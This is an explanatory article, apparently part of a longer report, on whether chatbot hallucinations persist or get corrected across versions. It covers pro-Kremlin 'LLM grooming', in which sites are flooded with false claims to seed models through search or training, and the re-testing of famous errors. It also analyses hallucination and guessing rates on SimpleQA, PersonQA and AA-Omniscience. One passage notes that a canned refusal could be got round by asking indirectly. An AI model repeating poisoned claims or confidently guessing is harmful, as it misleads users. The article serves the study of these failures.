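NewsGuard thinks some of these errors were caused deliberately. In March 2025 it reported that chatbots had repeated false claims from the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Kremlin websites, in 33% of their answers to relevant questions. The network published 3.6 million articles in 2024 that spread just 207 false claims, according to NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*. NewsGuard argued that the network was "grooming" chatbots by flooding the web with false stories so that models would learn them in training or find them in a search.

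Maxim Alyukov, Mykola Makhortykh and colleagues tested this idea in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, 2025). On April 22, 2025, they gave 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern, running each chatbot four times in each city. Five prompts came from NewsGuard's report, five closely followed obscure stories on Pravda sites, and three were about false claims that major news outlets had already refuted.

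Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim. Pravda sites were cited in 34 answers (8%), nearly all of them from Copilot, and only four of those used the site to support a false claim. Of the 34, 14 came from NewsGuard's prompts, 20 from prompts based on obscure Pravda stories, and none from prompts about well-known claims. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that chatbots mostly cite Pravda sites when better pages are scarce, and that users would rarely see such answers in normal use. They also criticize NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts and for counting answers even when they had flagged a claim as disinformation.

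NewsGuard replies to such criticism that people do ask leading questions and that some try to produce propaganda. It adds that a later replication will often give different results, because chatbots start citing refutations as soon as reporters publish them. Alyukov and colleagues ran their test five weeks after NewsGuard published its report, so a search could already find the report's own refutation. In NewsGuard's *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025), chatbots still failed to counter claims from the network 24% of the time, but this figure includes refusals.

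The study's low rates are good evidence that these four chatbots did not repeat Pravda's stories in bulk, but its case against deliberate seeding is weaker. Alyukov and colleagues expected successful grooming to produce Pravda links on all kinds of topics. But planted pages should work best where no other pages compete with them, so we would expect links only on obscure topics with or without deliberate seeding. Alyukov and colleagues reply that Pravda sites copy pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media cover the subject, so the network does not seem to target neglected subjects. Even if it doesn't, a network that publishes millions of articles will cover some of them.

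The two explanations can both be true of the same answer. Germain found a data void and deliberately filled it. NewsGuard itself, quoted by Euronews (2025), describes "data voids where only the malign actors offer information". How often this happens and what to do about it are still disputed.

If the main problem is a few networks, a company can block their websites. The Decoder reports that Copilot stopped quoting Pravda sites directly in March 2025 but then cited the network's posts on VK, a Russian social media platform. Alyukov and colleagues still found links to the sites themselves in April. If the main problem is a lack of good pages, someone has to write them, or search engines have to flag poor results to chatbots. Writing them isn't always enough, since the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) got misinformation from several models both before and after it published articles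 about the false claims.

### Fetched from a page or learned in training?

A chatbot can repeat a false claim from a web page because it has just fetched the page or because the page was in its training text. The answer can look the same to a user in both cases. The claim about Germain's championship must have come from search, since no developer trains and releases a new model within 24 hours of a blog post. If search is the only source of a falsehood, it should disappear when search is off, and it may disappear when a better page outranks the false one. A falsehood learned in training stays in the weights, and a chatbot can repeat it without any link for the user to check.

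Slocum and colleagues showed that models can learn false claims from synthetic documents, but each claim appeared in many documents written to teach it. A few joke articles among trillions of words of training data might have no noticeable effect.

One error does seem to have reached models through ordinary training text. "Vegetative electron microscopy" is a meaningless phrase that no chatbot invented. It probably arose when scanning software read across two columns of a 1950s paper, and a mistranslation from Persian may have spread it further. In 2025 Aaron Snoswell and colleagues in Australia gave language models passages from the original papers to continue. GPT-3 often completed them with the nonsense phrase, while the older GPT-2 and BERT did not, and newer models such as GPT-4o still produced it. Since the models were only continuing a text, a web search could not have supplied the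 phrase.

Models' errors can also build up when later models learn from their output. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues repeatedly fine-tuned a small language model on text written by its previous version, and after several rounds it produced nonsense. Developers mix model-written text with human writing and filter it, so the experiment doesn't show what happens to one false story on the open web.

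Training on web pages can also correct errors. According to NPR, the political scientist Morgan Wack and other researchers found that fact-checking articles in the training text may greatly improve models' answers about false stories.

No published study seems to have followed a specific chatbot fabrication onto the web and into the weights of a later model. Copilot's answer about the bears comes close, but Copilot could have found the claim by searching. Germain's hot dog claim would make a cleaner test because the date of his article is known. Someone could turn off search and ask two models from the same developer, one trained before February 2026 and one after, which technology journalist is best at eating hot dogs. The older model should not name Germain except by chance. If the newer one named him repeatedly, it would very probably have learned the claim in training.

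## Do later versions repeat errors that were published?

Later models have answered many of the famous questions correctly, but the evidence is weak because most people who retried a question did so only once or twice. The table lists some of these cases, a few of which involve arithmetic, drawing or common sense more than facts. It also includes one well-known fabrication that nobody seems to have retested publicly.

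| Question | Published answer | Later answer | Tries with the later model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which language does someone from Mykonos speak fluently? | Creole (GPT-2, January 2020) | Greek (GPT-3, June 2022) | One, plus a similar question |
| What is the record for walking across the English Channel? | 18 hours and 33 minutes (GPT-3, June 2022) | Reportedly handled correctly (ChatGPT, late 2022) | Not stated |
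| What is −1 × −1 × −1? | 1 (ChatGPT, early December 2022) | Error did not recur (ChatGPT, version of December 15) | Not stated |
| What pet does the AI critic Gary Marcus have? | A chicken named Henrietta (a chatbot, by 2023) | None published, apparently | – |
| What was the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation? | Three different wrong titles (three models, 2025) | Correct (GPT-5, 2025) | Not stated |
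| How should one play chess if knights and bishops trade names? | Advice for a supposedly new game (OpenAI's o1) | It is the same game (GPT-5.2, by January 2026) | Apparently one |
| Can you draw a possum with five body parts labeled? | Four of five labels wrong (GPT-5, 2025) | Right twice, then wrong twice (Gemini 3, by January 2026) | Four |

### Nonsense questions

In 2020 Lacker reported in *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test* that GPT-3 had stated that there are three bonks in a quoit and that it takes two rainbows to jump from Hawaii to seventeen. Two years later the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and his colleague David Bender published similar questions in The Economist. GPT-3 gave them a record time for walking across the English Channel and a date in 2016 for the second time Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge. Hofstadter took such answers as evidence of a "mind-boggling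 hollowness" in the model.

Within days, rictic, a user of the forum LessWrong, replied in *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense* (2022). rictic told text-davinci-002, a GPT-3 model of the time, to answer "yo be real" whenever a question was nonsense, and flipped a coin before each question to decide whether it would be sensible or nonsense. On the first and only attempt, the model reliably distinguished the two. This showed that it could reject nonsense when told to, which is much easier than rejecting it unprompted.

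One commenter explained the difference with probabilities. Suppose a model starts by giving a question a 1 in 10,000 chance of being nonsense. For the model to become 80% confident that it is nonsense, the question's wording must raise the odds from 1:9,999 to 4:1, a factor of about 40,000. If the instruction has already raised the starting chance to one in three, the wording only needs to raise the odds by a factor of 8. A crude clue, such as "Egypt" appearing near "transported", might be enough.

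Ernest Davis, who had earlier worked with Marcus on tests of GPT-3, suspected that the model was really separating ordinary questions from unusual ones. He gave it three worked examples and added a third possible answer, "I don't know". It then answered "yo be real" when he asked whether there are any Dutch landscape paintings within a mile of a hot dog stand, a sensible question whose answer is almost certainly yes. When he asked whether Homer quoted the Gettysburg Address in the *Iliad*, it answered "I don't know". It answered seven questions directly, five of them correctly. Davis (2022) published every run with this prompt and concluded that GPT-3 did better than chance but was "certainly not reliable".

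GPT-3's answers also varied when the same question was repeated. One commenter on rictic's post had asked for the names of President Warren Harding's great-grandparents, got "yo be real", and inferred that GPT-3 treats anything it can't answer as nonsense. Another commenter ran the question several more times. GPT-3 answered "Amos and Abigail Harding", "Amos and Arvilla Harding", "yo be real", and once the names of Harding's own parents. Amos Harding was a real ancestor, but one generation further back than the great-grandparents. A single run could have suggested either that GPT-3 refuses the question or that it invents a couple.

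rictic had left out the question about the Channel, so the second commenter tried that too. GPT-3 now gave the record as 14 hours and 45 minutes, set by Polly Glynn in 1994. Glynn is a real British lawyer known for defending asylum seekers. In 2015 a Sudanese refugee, Abdel Rahman Haroun, had walked nearly the whole length of the Channel Tunnel in about 11 hours, and the commenter wondered whether GPT-3 had mixed up the two. That may be a coincidence. It does mean that the question has something close to a true answer, so it was a poor choice for testing whether a model recognizes nonsense.

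A later comment reported that the newly released ChatGPT handled all of Hofstadter and Bender's questions without any special instruction. ChatGPT's pretraining text ended in 2021, before their article appeared, so it can't have learned the right responses from the article during pretraining. OpenAI could have included the questions in post-training, but nobody outside the company knows whether it did. The improvement was narrow. Within three months, ChatGPT accepted a false premise much more plausible than Egypt crossing a bridge, and told Gary Smith about 49 bears in space.

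### A dissertation and a chicken

The question about Kalai's dissertation is a better test of factual memory because it has one definite answer, *Probabilistic and On-line Methods in Machine Learning* (Carnegie Mellon University, 2001). According to *LLMs: The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), an essay on a York University website, GPT-5 gets it right. A model would not guess this title by luck, so even one correct answer shows that it got the title from some source.

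The correct title could have come from the model's weights or from the web. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, a month before Kalai and colleagues published their paper with the three wrong titles, so the model is very unlikely to have learned the correction from the paper in pretraining. But ChatGPT can search the web, and both the paper and library catalogs give the correct title. The essay doesn't mention whether search was on or how many times its writer asked.

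The essay adds that new fabrications appear as soon as one is fixed, but one of its examples is wrong. It says ChatGPT seriously confused two authors by attributing *The End* and *Human Extinction* to the same person. Émile P. Torres wrote both books, and published *The End* as Phil Torres. Anyone who re-tests a model therefore has to check the reference answers as carefully as the model's answers.

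The false claim that Marcus has a pet chicken named Henrietta is hard to re-test because too many people have written about it, which is the opposite of the problem with Kalai's dissertation. Marcus has told the story in talks and articles since 2023, so a current model may have learned both the claim and its denial, as with the bears. A re-test would have to ask about a less famous person whose pets somebody can verify.

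### What became of the error collection?

In January 2023 Marcus and Davis opened a public collection of errors that anyone could add to. Their launch article, *Large Language Models like ChatGPT say The Darnedest Things*, gave three reasons: a model's answers vary at random, outsiders can't check whether a right answer was copied from the secret training text, and no small group will think of everything worth testing. Marcus and Davis had been thinking about such tests for three years but had not thought to check whether the models could count.

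People submitted nearly 100 errors in the first five days. In one, ChatGPT made up four female US presidents. In another, it agreed that New Year's Day 2023 fell on Friday the 13th, and when the user asked for the date, it gave January 13th. The collection could have become a set of questions to put to every new model, but nobody seems to have published results from using it that way. Fox says in *AI in Business & Entrepreneurship* that the collection inspired a similar form for errors in business uses. Sean McGregor, the head of the AI Incident Database, asked to copy the data.

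The form would have made a re-test difficult anyway. It had fields for the model, a description of the error, and either a screenshot or the text, but none for the number of tries. Most contributors gave the model only as "ChatGPT". Marcus and Davis collected only errors because another site already gathered conversations of all kinds. As a result, nobody can work out an error rate from their collection. One early entry, about ChatGPT portraying a good scientist as a white man, has a note that ChatGPT no longer does this. Marcus and Davis say that OpenAI quickly patched it with a largely canned refusal, which people could still get around by asking indirectly.

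A different list on the software site GitHub, *ChatGPT failures*, had a line for whether each error was reproducible. The multiplication error in the table comes from this list. According to its entry, the error did not recur on the version of December 15, 2022, about ten days after someone posted it on Twitter. Because the interval was so short, chance is at least as likely an explanation as a better model.

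### Alexander against Marcus

In June 2022, Marcus and Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, disagreed about whether fixing individual errors means anything. Alexander had bet a reader called Vitor that image generators would soon stop making certain mistakes. In *My Bet*, he defended the bet by describing a cycle in which a company releases a model, and Marcus shows that it fails at something trivial and concludes that the task requires real intelligence. Alexander wrote that a year or two later a bigger model of the same type does the task, and critics find harder tasks.

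Alexander took nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed in a 2020 article by Marcus and ran them on a recent GPT-3 model. It got five to seven right, depending on how strictly one marks. Most of the prompts test common sense, such as how many trophies are on a table after you put down two and add another. He also ran six prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed, and scored the newer model at 4.5 out of 6. He tried a similar example alongside each one to check whether OpenAI had added the published prompts by hand, and concluded that it had not.

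In *What does it mean when an AI fails*, Marcus conceded that newer models were more likely to answer any given example correctly, at least from GPT-2 to GPT-3. But he saw "zero qualitative change", because he thought the models still had no working picture of the world, only more text to match patterns against. He also thought OpenAI might have added the examples to the training data, which outsiders can't inspect.

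Marcus's collaborator Davis found a flaw in Alexander's method that matters for every case in this section. Alexander had tried only prompts that the older model got wrong, so he could not have noticed any that got worse. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering each of 20 questions correctly. On the first run it fails about 10. If someone repeats only those 10 on the same model, about 5 come out right, and the model seems to have fixed half its errors. Repeating the other 10 would show about 5 new failures. When Davis ran the full set of questions from his and Marcus's 2020 article on the newer GPT-3, he found fewer absurd answers and some corrected ones, but also some that had got worse.

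Alexander claimed victory in the original bet in July 2025, using pictures from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Under the bet's generous terms, the model had to make ten pictures of each of five odd scenes, and he would win if, for three of the scenes, at least one picture was fully correct. A generator that gets a scene right 7% of the time has about a 52% chance of at least one success in ten tries (1 − 0.93¹⁰). This rule is reasonable for pictures, because a user can pick the best one, but it would be useless for facts, because the user would already have to know which of the ten answers was true.

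Marcus had offered a bet of his own, that he and Davis would find many failures of reasoning within a day of getting unrestricted access to GPT-4. Nobody seems to have taken the bet. He would probably have won, since GPT-4 wrongly said that 9677 is not prime and supported the claim with an incorrect multiplication. But he would win such a bet against any model that isn't close to perfect, and he allowed that GPT-4 might make fewer "absolute howlers per attempt".

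Alexander was right that particular errors of this kind tend to disappear within a few years, and Marcus was right that people would keep finding others. Marcus's stronger claim, that nothing had changed in kind, is harder to defend today, because a model that rejects the idea of Egypt crossing a bridge but misses a false detail buried in a news question fails on a different kind of question from GPT-3.

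The statistician Andrew Gelman takes a position between them in *Retroactively Validated Hype* (2026). He thinks companies often claim an ability before a model has it, and that a later model then acquires something like it. Gelman argues that when Smith publishes an error, engineers work on a general improvement as well as on that one answer. His example comes from Smith and involves OpenAI's o1 discussing a chess variant in which knights and bishops swapped both places and moves. Only the pieces' names had changed, but o1 described fresh complexity and "mind-bending tactics".

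Readers of Gelman's blog repeated the exercise. One reported that GPT-5.2, when set to reason first, identified the trick at once. Another found that Gemini 3 failed in its fast mode but identified its mistake when told to try again in its thinking mode. That reader warned that the exercise was on the web, so Gemini might have been trained on it or found it by searching. A third reader asked Gemini 3 Pro a related question, about tic-tac-toe on a board turned by 90 degrees. When Smith used an earlier model, it had answered that a left turn would challenge expert players more. Gemini 3 Pro answered that turning the board before the game changes nothing.

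### A possum that did not stay fixed

Smith had asked GPT-5 for a picture of a possum with five labeled body parts, and four of the labels were wrong. In January 2026, he reported in Mind Matters' *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Inherently Frail and Unreliable* that Google's Gemini 3 got all five labels right when he gave it the same request. A day later, its labels were again all correct, but there were six instead of five. Smith suspected that Google had seen his example and trained Gemini on it.

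To test this, he changed the request. When he asked for six body parts, the result was a "disaster", with labels such as "vibarisaie" and "fileiinspie". Images of a kangaroo and a rabbit with five labels each also had errors. A second request for a possum with six parts produced seven, all mislabeled. By then he was convinced that Gemini had learned only the published question, but when he tried the original request twice more, it failed both times.

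Smith changed his mind and wrote that randomness can make such tests misleading. His results support this. Gemini succeeded on the original request in two of four tries and on the variants in none of four. If it had the same chance of success every time, both successes would fall on the original request about 21% of the time (4/8 × 3/7). This isn't enough evidence to tell whether the original request was given a special fix.

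The comparison has other limits. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 come from different companies, so the first good pictures weren't evidence about a later version of the same model. Gemini also seems to have been worse at drawing labels than anatomy. When Smith asked it in text what a "vibarisaie" was, its reply suggested that he meant vibrissae, the scientific word for whiskers.

Nine months earlier, in Mind Matters' *Large Language Models*, Smith had granted that models were getting better at factual answers. He gave most of the credit to thousands of experts who correct errors in post-training. In Mind Matters' *The Core Problem with Large Language Models*, he objects to relying on these experts because they can't anticipate every question. This is a fair argument against depending on corrections one at a time, but the possum test doesn't support it, since the question that Google had supposedly anticipated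 failed as well.

### Same name, different answers

A model can change under the same product name without a noticeable announcement. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. In the paper's first draft, GPT-4's accuracy at deciding whether a number is prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. Many people took GPT-4's drop as proof that it had become much worse.

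The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that all 500 numbers in the test were prime, so the score depended heavily on which answer a model favored, as in the experiment on snowballing errors. They tried numbers that were not prime and concluded that the models mostly gave the same answer whether or not a number was prime, and that GPT-4's apparent loss of ability was a switch from one answer to the other.

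Chen, Zaharia and Zou then repeated the test with 500 primes and 500 non-primes. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% for the March version to 51% for the June version. This answers part of the criticism, because the March version could not have reached 84% by always answering "prime". Even if it got every prime right, it must have correctly classified at least 340 of the 500 non-primes. The June version's score is about what a model would get by giving the same answer every time.

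Largely for a similar reason, the share of GPT-4's computer programs that ran without changes fell from 52% to 10%. The June version put formatting marks around the code, which Chen, Zaharia and Zou counted as a failure because software that passes the output straight to a computer would stop working. The programs themselves weren't necessarily worse. GPT-4 also improved at questions that require combining several facts, while GPT-3.5 got worse at them. A false answer that disappears between two versions can therefore come back in a third.

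### How many tries are enough?

A published error is usually the most striking answer someone got, and it may have been rare. If a model invents an answer to a question in 5% of tries, asking again will produce a good answer 95% of the time, even if the model hasn't changed. Ten tries without an error are not much better evidence of a fix, because an unchanged model would pass that test about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰).

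To find out what a clean result rules out, take the highest error rate p that would still produce n clean tries at least 5% of the time. It solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Tries without an error | Error rate that is still possible (95% bound) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

For larger numbers of tries, 3 divided by n is a good approximation. The formula assumes that every try starts a new conversation with the same model and settings. Within one conversation, an early answer affects the later ones.

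Showing that a newer version is better requires testing the older one too. Suppose the older version invents an answer in 3 of 10 tries and the newer one in none. If both had the same error rate, all three errors would fall on the older version by chance about 11% of the time (10/20 × 9/19 × 8/18). Often this comparison is no longer possible. OpenAI shut down text-davinci-002 in January 2024, so any new test of Hofstadter and Bender's questions can only cover later versions.

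The tester also has to record exactly which system answered. The name "ChatGPT" isn't enough, because a developer's interface for programmers (an API) can give different results from the consumer product. Willison notes in *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* that the API was unaffected when the ChatGPT app refused to write "David Mayer" and other names. Someone who re-tested a false claim about one of those men in the app would have seen an error message and might have concluded that the claim was gone. A useful record includes the dated version of the model, the instructions it received, its randomness setting, the exact wording of the question and every answer.

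One set of tries needs web search off, to test the model, and another needs it on, to test the product. Results with search on may change from week to week as pages appear and disappear, so the record also needs the date.

### What would a pass or a failure mean?

A tester who wants to know whether a model invents fewer facts in general needs questions that no developer could have trained on. They should be similar to the famous question in kind and difficulty, and stay private until the test is over. For Kalai's dissertation, they could be about the dissertation titles of 100 equally obscure researchers, with the answers checked in library catalogs. For the Channel, they could be about records for walking across the Irish Sea or the Baltic. Some questions need true premises, such as one about the record for swimming the Channel, so that a model that rejects every premise doesn't get a perfect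 score.

Asking a few questions many times can make a result look more precise than it is. Suppose a tester asks 20 fresh questions ten times each and gets 200 correct answers. The approximation for 200 tries would give a bound of 1.5%, but it assumes that the answers are independent. Answers to the same question tend to be alike, and the test covered only 20 questions. The bound on the share of similar questions that would get at least one wrong answer in ten tries is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14%.

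If a later model correctly answers a question made famous by an earlier model's error, either the error has become rarer for that wording or the tester got lucky. The error may be rarer because the model is better, post-training included a corrected example, the training text included an article about the mistake, or the model used search. If the model also correctly answers new questions of the same kind with search off, a correction aimed only at the famous question can't explain the result, and a more general improvement is the most likely explanation.

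If a later model answers the famous question correctly but fails new ones, that suggests somebody fixed the published error or the model learned about it from the web. The same pattern would appear if the new questions were harder, so the tester has to check that an older model got both kinds wrong about equally often. When a question has a false premise, the tester should count "I don't know" separately from corrections and inventions. In Davis's test, for example, "I don't know" is a poor answer to whether Homer quoted Lincoln, but it isn't a fabrication.

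A model could also answer the famous question wrongly but new questions of the same kind correctly. This would suggest that the original falsehood has spread and that the model is repeating it, as Copilot very probably did with the 49 bears. For example, if a chatbot said that Marcus has a chicken named Henrietta but declined to invent pets for a hundred other people, it would have learned both to fabricate less and to repeat one old fabrication.

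## How have measured error rates changed from version to version?

Re-testing one famous question shows little about a model's other answers. A benchmark gives every model the same hundreds or thousands of questions, so it can show whether a newer version makes fewer errors overall. But a model's error rate can vary widely between benchmarks. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, has had error rates of 1.5%, 30% and 63% on three benchmarks.

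According to *OpenAIs o3 and o4-mini hallucinate way higher than previous models* (2025), the 1.5% comes from a Hugging Face leaderboard that counts hallucinations in summaries of about 1,000 documents. The 30% is GPT-4o's rate on PersonQA, OpenAI's set of questions about people. The 63% is calculated from Google researchers' results on SimpleQA Verified, a set of hard questions about little-known facts. The rates differ largely because summarizing a document is easier than recalling an obscure birthday, but also because testers calculate "hallucination rate" in different ways.

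### Four ways to count the same answers

Suppose two models take the same 100-question test. Model A answers 40 correctly and 55 wrongly, and abstains on 5. Model B also answers 40 correctly, but answers only 15 wrongly and abstains on 45.

| Measure | Calculation | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Right answers ÷ all questions | 40% | 40% |
| Abstention rate | Abstentions ÷ all questions | 5% | 45% |
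| Wrong-answer rate | Wrong answers ÷ all questions | 55% | 15% |
| Guessing rate | Wrong answers ÷ questions not answered correctly | 55/60 = 92% | 15/60 = 25% |

Models A and B have the same accuracy, although A gives more than three times as many wrong answers. The wrong-answer rate measures how often a user would read something false. The guessing rate measures how often a model answers wrongly instead of abstaining when it doesn't give the right answer, so it can be high even when few replies are false. For example, a third model that answered 80 of 100 questions correctly and 18 wrongly, and abstained on 2, would have a guessing rate of 18/20, or 90%, but only 18% of its replies would be false. That is close to model B's 15%, and the third model would give twice as many right answers.

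### SimpleQA and its corrected version

In late 2024, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* introduced SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short questions on subjects from geography to TV shows. The questions were hard enough that GPT-4o and Claude scored below 50%.

*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) reports many flaws in the SimpleQA questions. For example, 119 of them asked when Colombian municipalities were founded. Some answer keys were wrong and others were too strict. The key for the number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018 was 2,111,578, so a model that answered 2,111,532 got no credit. Haas and colleagues, who work at Google, removed duplicates, corrected answers and allowed a range for many numbers. Allowing ranges raised the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5 to 58.4, although the model had not changed.

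They kept 1,000 questions and tested 13 models on them without search. (With tools such as search, scores were nearly perfect.) The wrong-answer and guessing rates below follow from the accuracy and abstention figures they published:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 62.6% | 3.0% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 | 39.8% | 59.5% | 0.7% | 99% |
| o3 | 51.6% | 47.7% | 0.7% | 99% |
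| GPT-5 | 50.9% | 43.7% | 5.4% | 89% |
| o4-mini | 23.0% | 73.5% | 3.5% | 95% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 17.3% | 23.1% | 59.6% | 28% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 10.2% | 32.0% | 57.8% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 10.2% | 73.8% | 16.0% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3% | 43.6% | 1.1% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.5% | 21.4% | 66.1% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2% | 16.3% | 64.5% | 20% |

OpenAI's larger models improved mainly by getting more answers right. GPT-5 gave wrong answers to 44% of the questions, compared with 63% for GPT-4o, and it still rarely abstained. OpenAI's smaller models improved by abstaining more. GPT-5 Mini answered fewer questions correctly than o4-mini, released a few months earlier, but it gave less than a third as many wrong answers because it abstained on 60% of the questions.

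This improvement hardly shows in the official ranking, where GPT-5 Mini is only one place above o4-mini. The ranking uses the F1 score, which combines accuracy on all questions with accuracy on the questions a model attempted:

F1 = 2 × right answers / (all questions + attempted questions)

GPT-4o has a higher F1 score than Claude Opus 4 (34.9 against 28.3), although it gave almost four times as many wrong answers. Under the F1 formula, one more guess raises the expected score if its chance of being right is more than half the current score. For GPT-4o, that means any guess with more than about a 17% chance of being right. This incentive to guess is weaker than the one Kalai and colleagues found in ordinary scoring.

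The way Haas and colleagues chose the questions also affects the comparison between versions. When choosing among similar questions, they preferred ones that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered wrongly, which lowers GPT-4o's score. GPT-5 leads GPT-4o by 17 points on SimpleQA Verified but by only 12 on the original SimpleQA.

A benchmark's questions and answers can also end up in a model's training text, a problem called contamination. SimpleQA has been public since 2024, and SimpleQA Verified reuses its questions. A model trained later could have learned some answers from a copy of the test.

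The grading also misses some fabrications. SimpleQA Verified uses a language model to grade only the part of a response that directly answers the question. A response that gives the right birth date for the Algerian artist Mohammed Racim and then adds an invented award would get full credit. The grader counts a wrong date as wrong even when the response warns that the date is uncertain, though that warning would help a user.

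### PersonQA and the step back from o1 to o3

The best-known increase in a measured error rate came in April 2025. In the system card for o3 and o4-mini, a document about the models' safety and performance, OpenAI (2025) compared them with o1, an earlier reasoning model:

| Model | PersonQA accuracy | PersonQA hallucination rate | SimpleQA accuracy | SimpleQA hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
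| o1 | 47% | 16% | 47% | 44% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 49% | 51% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 20% | 79% |

OpenAI expected o4-mini to do worse because smaller models know less about the world. The result for o3 was more surprising, because o3 was better than o1 at many other tasks. OpenAI attributed this result to o3 making more claims overall, including more correct and more incorrect ones, but wrote that more research was needed.

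The figures fit this explanation. OpenAI's hallucination rate seems to be the share of all questions answered wrongly, since accuracy and hallucination never add up to more than 100%. If so, the share of PersonQA questions that got neither a right nor a wrong answer was 37% for o1 and 8% for o3. Per 100 questions, o3 attempted 29 more than o1, and gave 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones. The guessing rate rose from 30% to 80%. Comparing accuracy alone would make o3 look better and miss the increase in wrong answers.

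A longer series from PersonQA shows no steady trend. GPT-4o's hallucination rate was 30%, o1's was 16%, GPT-4.5's was 19% in February 2025 and o3's was 33% two months later. Besides their order of release, these models differ in size and in how they reason.

PersonQA is also hard to check, because outsiders haven't seen the questions and so can't look for wrong answer keys. Willison (2025) wrote that, as far as he could tell, OpenAI had shared no further details of the test, and he doubted that o3's result justified dozens of headlines. Outsiders can check SimpleQA. OpenAI's self-reported figures imply an F1 score of 49 for o3 on that test, close to the 50 that the Google team got when it ran the original version itself.

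The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers OpenAI's current flagship, no longer includes PersonQA or SimpleQA in its section on hallucinations.

### AA-Omniscience, from GPT-5 to Gemini 4

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, provides a longer record that no model developer controls. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in law, health, software engineering and other fields. An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and they are meant to be so difficult that only an expert would know the answers. The models have no access to search, and they are told to answer only when confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong.

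The score, called the Omniscience Index, is

100 × (right answers − wrong answers) / all questions

The benchmark's score ranges from −100 to 100, and abstentions and partly correct answers count as zero. As with TruthRL's rewards, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%. The benchmark's separate "hallucination rate" is the guessing rate, whereas OpenAI seems to have used the wrong-answer rate for PersonQA.

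In November 2025, only 3 of the first 36 models tested on a new AI reliability benchmark scored above zero. A program that answered "I don't know" to every question would have scored zero and placed fourth. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8, although Grok 4 and GPT-5 gave more correct answers. Within days, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 13, mostly because of its higher accuracy, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

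The scores rose quickly in 2026. On its spring leaderboard, Artificial Analysis gave scores of 33 to Gemini 3.1 Pro, 26 to Claude Opus 4.7 and 20 to GPT-5.5. By September, it reported 44 for GPT-6 Astra and 43 for Claude Fable 5.1. In October, the company replaced the test with a new version. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranks Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. GPT-6 Astra is not in the top three.

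For some models, the missing figures can be calculated from the published ones. The wrong-answer rate is accuracy minus the index. Carbon's accuracy isn't among the top three, but it can be calculated from its index of 54 and guessing rate of 11%. If its accuracy is c percent, then c − 0.11 × (100 − c) = 54, so c is about 59.

| Model | Test version | Index | Accuracy | Wrong-answer rate | Guessing rate |
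|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | v1 | 4.8 | 36% | about 31% | about 49% |
| GPT-5 | v1 | about −10 | 39% | about 49% | 81% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | v1 | 13 | about 53% | about 40% | about 85% |
| GPT-5.5 | v1 | 20 | 57% | about 37% | about 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | v1 | 43 | 67% | about 24% | about 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | v1.1 | 46 | 68% | about 22% | about 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | v1.1 | 54 | about 59% | about 5% | 11% |

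GPT-5.5 gave fewer wrong answers than GPT-5 because it answered more questions correctly. When it could not give the right answer, it guessed instead of declining about as often as GPT-5 did. Claude Fable 5.1 answers still more questions correctly, but it gets the rest wrong more often than it declines them. Even the newest models can therefore score well without being cautious.

Google's models changed much more. Gemini 3 Pro answered about 40% of the questions wrong. Less than a year later, Gemini 4 Carbon answered about 5% wrong and a slightly larger share correctly. The two figures come from different versions of the test. However, the newer version leaves out questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the change of test is unlikely to explain the drop in wrong answers.

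Another new Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest guessing rate on the list, at 4%. It isn't in the top three, so its index can't be higher than 46 and its accuracy must be below 50%. It gives very few false answers, but it fails to fully answer about half of the questions or more. Whether it is better than Fable 5.1 depends on whether the user prefers an answer to check or no answer.

A model can have a low guessing rate and still know very little. The lowest rate on the September list, 1%, was that of MiniCPM5-1B, which has about one billion weights. A model that small can know few expert-level facts, so it must have declined to answer nearly every question. A model's general ability doesn't predict its index well either. Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, did better in the first round than several newer models that were stronger at other tasks.

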